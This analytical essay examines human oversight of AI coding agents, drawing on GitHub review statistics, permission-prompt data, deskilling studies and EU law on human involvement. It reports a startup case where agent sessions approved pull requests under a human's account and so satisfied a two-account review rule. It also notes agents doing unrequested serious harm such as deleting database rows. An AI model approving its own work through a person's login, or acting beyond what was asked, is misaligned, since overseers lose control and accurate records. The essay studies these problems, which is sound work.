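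Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This may be good advice, because an engineer who stops work to examine one risky change to a system she knows is in a very different position from a tester who has just clicked through 50 prompts on somebody else's project. But Anthropic didn't test anyone in the engineer's position, so we don't know how much more she would catch.

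## What do the records of real software projects show?

Researchers can't easily give the people in an experiment a project they care about, but the records of real projects cover people working on their own software. Many teams keep their code on GitHub, which logs who opened, commented on, approved and merged each pull request. Researchers can use these logs to measure how often people reviewed AI-written code, but not what share of the errors they caught, because nobody knows in advance which changes are bad.

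### Pull requests with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in public GitHub projects with at least 100 "stars", a rough sign of popularity. Of these pull requests, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and only 16 per cent had any review from a human.

People's own code often goes in without review too, so the researchers also compared agents' and humans' pull requests within the same projects.

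| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | Humans, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, the proportion of pull requests that received some human review was nearly the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. In the remaining projects, only about 10 per cent of agents' pull requests received any. The low overall figure therefore depends a lot on which projects the agents worked in. Some of the remaining projects may have only one developer, with nobody else to review the code.

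Equal shares don't necessarily mean that people took equal care, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The comments also differed. In the shared projects, about 26 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 per cent on human pull requests. The researchers put most of the other comments into a broad category that includes "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks", because they couldn't reliably separate such remarks from real criticism.

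A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their 30 per cent leaves out anyone who read the code and approved it silently. It also includes people who only wrote "thanks".

Silent approvals may be very common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the private records of a mid-sized software company, where about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no written comment. A study that looked only at comments would have missed these approvals. But a silent approval is weak evidence that the reviewer read the code, since a reviewer who read only the title could leave one too.

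### More reviews, with less in them

Review habits have changed quickly, so a single figure can soon be out of date. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14 per cent, the normal level for human-written pull requests. People seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then started reviewing it much as they review each other's.

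Yu (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. They approved it in 30.1 per cent of their early reviews and 36.8 per cent of their later ones, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

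Yu thinks the reviewers had got used to agents' work and were struggling with a growing queue. The agents might also have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu found that the pull requests hadn't become smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality.

Agarwal and colleagues treat their result and Yu's as conflicting. Both could be right, because more pull requests can have a reviewer while each reviewer does less.

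At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the company had about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only one and a half times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

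The typical reviewer there commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for writing about code and approved the rest without comment. Someone counting only approvals would have concluded that they were reviewing more than ever. Comments per line have also fallen in open-source AI research projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

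### Who counts as a second person?

Review normally means that somebody other than the author looks at the work, but when an agent does the work, it isn't obvious who the author is. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on average across projects, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40 per cent of its merged pull requests. The author was the only person to examine 22 per cent of human-written ones.

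If the agent counts as the author, that developer is an independent reviewer. Adding up the categories then gives independent human review for about 66 per cent of agents' pull requests, compared with 48 per cent of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25 per cent. The same records can therefore suggest that agents' work gets more independent review than human work or much less, depending on who counts as the author.

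The answer should probably depend on what the developer knew. If Ruth had mistakenly told the agent to count the shop's 30 days from the order, she would probably approve code that did so, since it would match her own mistake. But if she knew the rule and the agent had misread it, her review could catch the error even though she had started the task.

The person who submits a pull request often merges it too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter had merged 78 per cent of the agents' merged pull requests, against 58 per cent of the human ones. Agents' work still got in less easily than humans' in the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined for fixes to slow code. These projects merged 61 per cent of the human pull requests that nobody but the author had approved, mostly because the authors merged them themselves, but only 12 per cent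 of the equivalent agent ones.

Reviewers may be reacting partly to the name on the account. In crewAI, one of the five projects, the same code deletion was merged when submitted under a person's name but stalled under a bot's. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI had no outside review or comment, while those from an AI alone drew more attention.

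The name on a pull request is often a poor guide to who did the work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests for infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks. It classed 27,842 pull requests by agents as "silent" and 10,779 as "disclosed". Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human sample after finding signs that software had written them. Comparisons of "human" and "AI" code probably still mix the two to some extent.

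### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Approval records have the same problem, because they identify accounts and an agent can use a person's account. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. With some of the tools, agents had opened at least 96 per cent of the pull requests, but according to these records, humans still made almost all the final decisions to merge.

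Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Its three engineers build software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential documents. Clients wanted evidence that the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls. As part of that evidence, the company required every change to pass certain tests and be approved by an account other than the author's before it could enter the main version of the code.

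Between 3 and 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main version, excluding a bot's routine updates. Manji used GitHub's records to check whether each change followed the rule. The approval and the passing tests both had to come before the merge and apply to the exact version merged. All 263 changes met these requirements. Some merges the rule didn't cover, from earlier weeks or on other branches, lacked this evidence.

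But 71 of the 263, or 27 per cent, had been approved only by an agent using Manji's account. Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once, all under the same GitHub login. One session reviewed colleagues' changes and submitted approvals, often through a script that approved a change only if its tests had passed. In at least 57 of the 71 cases, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub showed each approval as an ordinary one from the technical lead. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

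GitHub's record proves which account approved which version, and when. Saved transcripts of the sessions show that an agent issued the command. Neither source shows who decided to approve. Manji had made some of the decisions and had a session pass them on, had left others to sessions instructed to look for faults, and kept no note of which were which.

A person decided all 263 if Manji personally decided all 71, but at most 192 (73 per cent) if Manji decided none of them. We can't narrow that range because nobody can now reconstruct the decisions.

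Even the count of 192 human decisions may be too high, since Manji had no transcripts from the other engineers' machines. One of them used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. That engineer reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line", where the diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes. This could still be a good review, but a person who checks only an agent's findings may overlook problems the agent didn't find.

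Ines is at least in the loop, because she presses the button herself. Bashi AI's rule only required approval from a second *account*. When a session made the decision, there may have been no second human in the loop, even though one was listed in the log.

One of the engineers also said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values. The other found a test that had passed in the automated check but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Both relied on independent evidence, as Ruth does, but GitHub logged their approvals in the same form as everyone else's.

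An approval can also leave out a reviewer's conditions. One engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first fixed a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as ordinary ones, and both changes were merged before anyone had fixed the figure.

Bashi AI is one small company, and Manji ran the agents, managed the engineers and wrote the study. We can't tell from this case how common such approvals are, but it does show that they can satisfy a strict rule. They would also be hard to find in public data. Duma and colleagues removed accounts that behaved like bots, but that filter might easily miss an agent that sometimes uses a real developer's login.

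### Actions that leave no diff

Besides writing code, a coding agent may read a password file, contact an outside service or delete data, and these actions may not appear in the pull request. A team that inspects every line of the finished code could miss them.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review generated code and how they check an agent's actions, and 202 answered the question on code review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the less careful reviewers. With a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance. We can therefore infer little about how closely someone checks an agent's actions from how carefully they read its code.

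The survey covered seven types of action that developers might approve without careful checking. They were least likely to do this with requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21 per cent still did it often. For access to the internet or connected tools, the figure was 36 per cent. People who inspected diffs were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

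Developers who knew about the dangers of agents didn't seem to be more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Other differences between the groups could still explain it.

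The developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be reasonable. Records of what the agents did would help identify which approvals were careless, but only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

### What people reject

People don't approve everything that an agent puts in front of them. Anthropic reports that users of its own product, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

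The approval rate doesn't reveal how many dangerous commands people catch. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and users reject 300. They might have stopped all the dangerous commands and 200 harmless ones, or none of the dangerous commands and 300 harmless ones. In the notation used for the experiments, the rejection rate is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and a log of clicks gives only the total. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers could measure *d* because the researchers had chosen the dangerous command themselves.

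The 97 per cent approval rate also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Presumably, some of the people who paid least attention to prompts had switched them off, so they no longer counted towards the approval rate.

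A user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attributed around 70 per cent of the planning decisions to people, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People may argue with plans because they think the plan is theirs to decide.

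People are also better placed to judge plans than commands. Someone who runs an online shop can see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the refund policy, without knowing the programming language. To judge a command, they would have to know what it does to the machine. The difference between 39 and 3 per cent is consistent with people engaging more with questions they can answer, although plans probably also give them more to object to.

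### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

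Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step (the gate described earlier) to watching and stepping in when necessary (the switch). That interpretation is reasonable, and automatic approval is not always neglect.

Anthropic mentions some of the other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code made new users approve actions by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a setting they disliked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

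More interruptions don't necessarily mean more errors caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted, but the log doesn't show whether they were watching during those turns.

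Anthropic also estimated how often a person was involved when other companies' software used Claude. It found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. The estimates came from a model that sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats them as upper limits. They don't measure what the people involved understood.

### Harm in flagged sessions

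The most direct comparison of outcomes comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review in May and June 2026, all from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, where an automated check reviews each action.

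This supports Anthropic's case for auto mode, but users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. Some may have kept manual approval for high-stakes changes, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and could look worse even if manual approval protects people better.

The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 24 of which involve serious harm, and the safety system flags all 24. If it flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes are equally safe. If it instead flags manual sessions more readily, auto mode's real advantage is larger than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode.

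A randomised test would assign users to a mode by chance and then count serious harm in all their sessions, flagged or not. Random assignment would spread the dangerous work roughly evenly between the groups. The test would need very many sessions because serious harm seems rare.

### After the merge

A project's records also cover what happens after a change is approved. If less review let more faults through, developers should have to undo more changes later. He and colleagues found no such increase at the company where written human review had fallen by almost half. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes were merged.

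This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or people had never caught much. There may also be faults that nobody has noticed yet, since one like the shop's refund error could easily go unnoticed for more than two weeks.

Records are more reliable for events that the platform logs automatically. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found that occasional contributors were more likely than a project's main developers to merge agents' changes without running automated checks. A missing test run is better evidence than a missing comment, because the platform logs a run whether or not anyone writes about it. Records also allowed He and colleagues to show that each reviewer's load had doubled, which a company can act on before anything goes wrong. Calculating a detection rate, though, requires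 knowing how many bad changes there were, including those that nobody has found yet.

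## Does handing work to AI weaken the people who must review it?

Most people who review agents' code today learned to judge code by writing it, and many now write very little. If their judgment depends on practice, a team could keep the same reviewers and approval step for years while its reviews slowly got worse, with no visible change in GitHub's logs.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Industrial engineers met this problem decades ago, when they automated plants and aircraft but kept a person to watch the controls and take over in an emergency. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this arrangement undermines itself.

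Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, and they leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes dealing with breakdowns. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched the machine for a long time may perform like a beginner again. A breakdown also tends to call for unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than normal.

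Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it.

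Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

The point about knowledge applies well to code review, though some of the rest doesn't, because a reviewer seldom has to take over within seconds and most changes can wait until the next day. The test that caught the online shop's refund error used a parcel that arrived late. To think of that case, somebody had to suspect that dates would cause trouble, and programmers often learn to suspect this by getting dates wrong themselves. A reviewer who hasn't written date code for five years might read it easily without thinking of a late parcel.

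### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the idea that people who let a system do the work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, so they get worse at both. These people then rely on shortcuts when they review the system's work. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

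They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a company trains its agent on users' approvals and counts a quick approval as a success. Training will then favour whatever people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These outputs make later reviews shallower, and the company then trains the agent on the approvals from those reviews.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues contains no new measurements, and the evidence for its claims varies. Several experiments suggest that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. Researchers have observed developers taking the shortcuts, but that doesn't show that the same developers reviewed better before they had agents. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't cite a case of it. Some of their evidence comes from quite different work, such as recordings of brain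 activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

The slogan also fails to distinguish between kinds of oversight. Someone who studies every change closely is practising the skill of reading code, and may get better at it. Bainbridge predicted harm from a lack of practice, which oversight causes only if it replaces the practice and gives people little to do.

### Learning with an assistant

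The best-known experiment on programmers is Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The experiment gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

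The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is close to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

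They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
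| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it worked in almost the same way as those who just pasted the code in, but scored more than twice as high. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more motivated or more capable from the start.

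The experiment measured how much people learned about something new in under an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as fast as they could, which may have discouraged them from stopping to learn.

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people using an agent don't even have to think about what to ask. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found some support for this. They had 54 students build a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent helped students finish, but they understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it without an agent. Students who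 pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. They knew their understanding was weaker but preferred agents because they were quick and easy.

The effect probably depends on who is using the AI and why. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to two elite contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the university contest ICPC. A likely reason is that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more effectively. Code review doesn't select people this way unless employers test reviewers without AI.

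### Doctors on days without AI

Evidence about experienced professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021, then used it on some days and switched it off on others.

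The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI.

The lower detection rate doesn't by itself show that doctors became less skilled, because it also depends on how many patients have adenomas. If, for example, 40 per cent of patients had adenomas in both periods, the share of those patients in whom doctors found them fell from 71 to 56 per cent. But nobody knows the true share of patients with adenomas, and the patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate still fell after the researchers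 adjusted for patients' age and sex. They had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a drop in effort more than a loss of ability, and people can regain effort much faster than ability.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before that period and 27.2 per cent after it. The seven less experienced doctors did so more often while they had the AI, but once the researchers adjusted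 for differences between patients, they did no better or worse afterwards than before.

These results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they had largely ignored it, there was no reason for their own skills to decline. And the trial was too small to exclude a decline, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to roughly 23 per cent.

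Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura's team, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Skills may take much longer than three months to disappear. Scientific American describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Coding agents haven't been widely used for long enough to run a similar study on programmers.

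### Comprehension debt

Even a brilliant programmer whose skills were intact would struggle to review the online shop's refund code the day after she joined, because she wouldn't know how the code fits together or why. *Comprehension debt* is the growing gap between what a body of code does and what the people in charge of it understand. It resembles losing the feel for the plant that Bainbridge described, except that it can build up over years.

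Agarwal and colleagues studied what programmers think causes it. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and had a language model label passages in a sample of 3,100. They then turned the labels, largely by hand, into a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

In this theory, reading changes closely during review is one of the main ways a team learns how its own code works. When agents produce more than people can read, reviewers skim, understand less of the code and find the next change harder to judge. AI-written code makes this worse because often nobody can explain why it was written the way it was. An agent can give an explanation if asked, but a reviewer who relies on it is in the same position as Tom, who trusted the agent's summary of the refund change.

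The theory also predicts that comprehension debt can grow even when people review carefully, if they look only at overall design and results. One practitioner wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." This fairly describes the software factory's scenarios, which may work well until somebody has to change the code.

This theory describes what practitioners believe. Some posts may come from companies selling review tools, and some may be AI-written. Agarwal and colleagues present the links as claims for others to test.

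Their measurements of public projects don't test them either, but they do suggest where people may not understand the work well. Perhaps nobody understands a change that an agent writes and nobody reviews, whereas a person who writes an unreviewed change probably understands it.

Teams did not review 25 per cent of the agents' pull requests that fixed bugs, 41 per cent of refactorings, which are meant to reorganise code without changing what it does, and 69 per cent of changes to tests. Rationing attention this way carries risks, though it looks sensible. The shop's faulty change was presented as a refactoring, and reviewers who no longer read all the code rely heavily on tests.

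The typical agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. The typical human one went from about five hours to eight. People may be spending longer on agents' work, or that work may be waiting longer in a queue.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Expert reviewers are in demand outside software too. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe what they heard from industry at a panel they held at Victoria University of Wellington. Staff with little expertise in a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who spends hours correcting it. The drafter used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer 20 per cent, but Tate and Yang say these shares have now more than reversed.

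Taken literally, those shares mean a firm that once needed one reviewer for every four drafters would now need at least four reviewers for every drafter. Few firms are likely to hire them. One senior manager told Tate and Yang about a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes let errors through, and some burn out and leave. Their replacements may be junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI and sign off quickly. Meanwhile, firms are hiring fewer juniors, so fewer people are gaining the experience to become experts.

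This is a comment piece based on a panel and conversations, and the percentages are rough impressions. But Bainbridge raised the same worry about successors, and interviews with developers are consistent with it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, most participants said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI.

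A more hopeful finding from the same interviews is that juniors still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, architecture and business rules. They had mostly stopped asking about syntax or which library to use, because AI answers those questions. A junior who asks whether the 30-day refund period starts with the order or the delivery is learning what a reviewer of the refund code most needs to know.

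### Skills that nobody needs

Perhaps some of these losses don't matter. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way without it, but most still get where they're going. If agents write the code from now on, forgetting how to write it may be equally harmless, and people can spend the time learning new skills.

There is some evidence that software engineers are trading some skills for others. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, but getting better at designing software and directing agents. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) says that people now need to be able to break a problem into parts, write prompts, review, and know when not to delegate, and that schools and employers will have to teach these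 skills explicitly. But the survey's respondents said they were breaking problems into parts less than before, so using agents may not teach people everything they need to supervise them.

Losing a skill is harmless only if none of a person's remaining work depends on it. A reviewer can safely forget the name of Python's function for adding days to a date, because a wrong name produces an obvious error. But a reviewer who forgets that orders and deliveries happen on different days may miss a mistake that produces no error message. Many practitioners doubt that the skills needed to review work can be separated so neatly from those needed to build it. One quoted by Agarwal and colleagues asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Yet people do judge things they can't make, as a shop owner can judge an agent's plan.

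A doctor's unaided ability matters even if the AI is always switched on, because a reviewer has to catch the AI's mistakes and the AI is no help with those. If the AI is always on, we should also compare doctors using it with the same doctors before they had it. The Polish doctors did no better with AI. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of procedures with it, compared with 28.4 per cent before it arrived, though the difference could be chance.

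### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could run a longer trial on programmers at work. For a year, half would leave all their coding to agents, while the other half would still write some code by hand each week. At the start and end of the year, everyone would review a mix of sound code changes and changes with planted faults, so that researchers could measure how many faults they caught and how many false alarms they raised. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of faults caught would take around 400 reviews of faulty changes in each group, or about 40 programmers reviewing ten each. In practice the trial would need more reviews, because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other.

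Some of the faults should be in the programmers' own product and some in unfamiliar code. If people who had stopped writing code got worse at finding faults only in their own product, comprehension debt would be the more likely cause. If they got worse at both, they would probably have lost general skill. Researchers should also include faults that AI reviewers miss, since a decline limited to faults that AI reviewers catch would support the view that programmers no longer needed the lost skills.

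The researchers should then have everyone write code by hand for a few weeks and test them again. If a short refresher restored their skill, employers could treat the loss as a modest training cost. A refresher wouldn't help newcomers who never had the skill, so a separate trial would have to follow them from their first job.

Keeping one group from using AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Over a year, with real deadlines, even more programmers might quietly go back to their agents.

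## What does the law require beyond a person's presence?

Legislators wrote human reviewers into the law without waiting for trials like that. The EU, the UK and parts of the US now have rules that depend on whether a person took part in an automated decision. We can compare these rules by asking whether someone who merely clicks "approve" would satisfy each one.

Few laws on human oversight cover pull requests. They mostly protect people affected by a system's decisions, so suppose that Ines, Tom and Ruth leave the online shop to work for a bank. The bank's software recommends granting or refusing each loan, and one of them must confirm the recommendation. Ines glances at the applicant's name and clicks. Tom reads the software's explanation. Ruth checks the recommendation against the applicant's payslips and bank statements.

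### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

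The article doesn't apply if a human took part in the decision. A bank therefore has a reason to put someone in the loop even if that person never improves a decision. An overview by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes automated decisions as those made "without any human involvement" (*Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*). If that description were taken literally, Ines's click would put every loan outside the rule.

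Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On this reading, Ines's click doesn't count as human involvement.

Ines is harder to catch from the records. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's early advice to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because, if the software is right about 98 loans in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98 per cent of the time and Ines will agree every time. A batch of 100 loans even has a 13 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and then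 their records would be identical.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered more than whether a human made the final decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores work but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders decided whom to lend to.

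The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

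Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a lender's clerk who must confirm each refusal is in the loop, however closely she follows the score. They treat it as a separate question whether the score legally counts as a decision. The judgment shows why this separation is needed, since a lender can add a clerk without changing what determines the result. But the court didn't say how much weight a lender can give a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

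Even if Ines's click doesn't count as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't require the bank to replace her with Ruth. The bank could try to show that automated decisions are necessary for its loan contracts, dismiss all three reviewers, and have someone look only at the refusals that applicants contest.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing people's credit, choosing job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, the *provider*, which develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

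- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If Ines has never learned what the lending software does, the bank has probably breached this duty. The provider probably hasn't met its own duty if the software shows her only a name and a button. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

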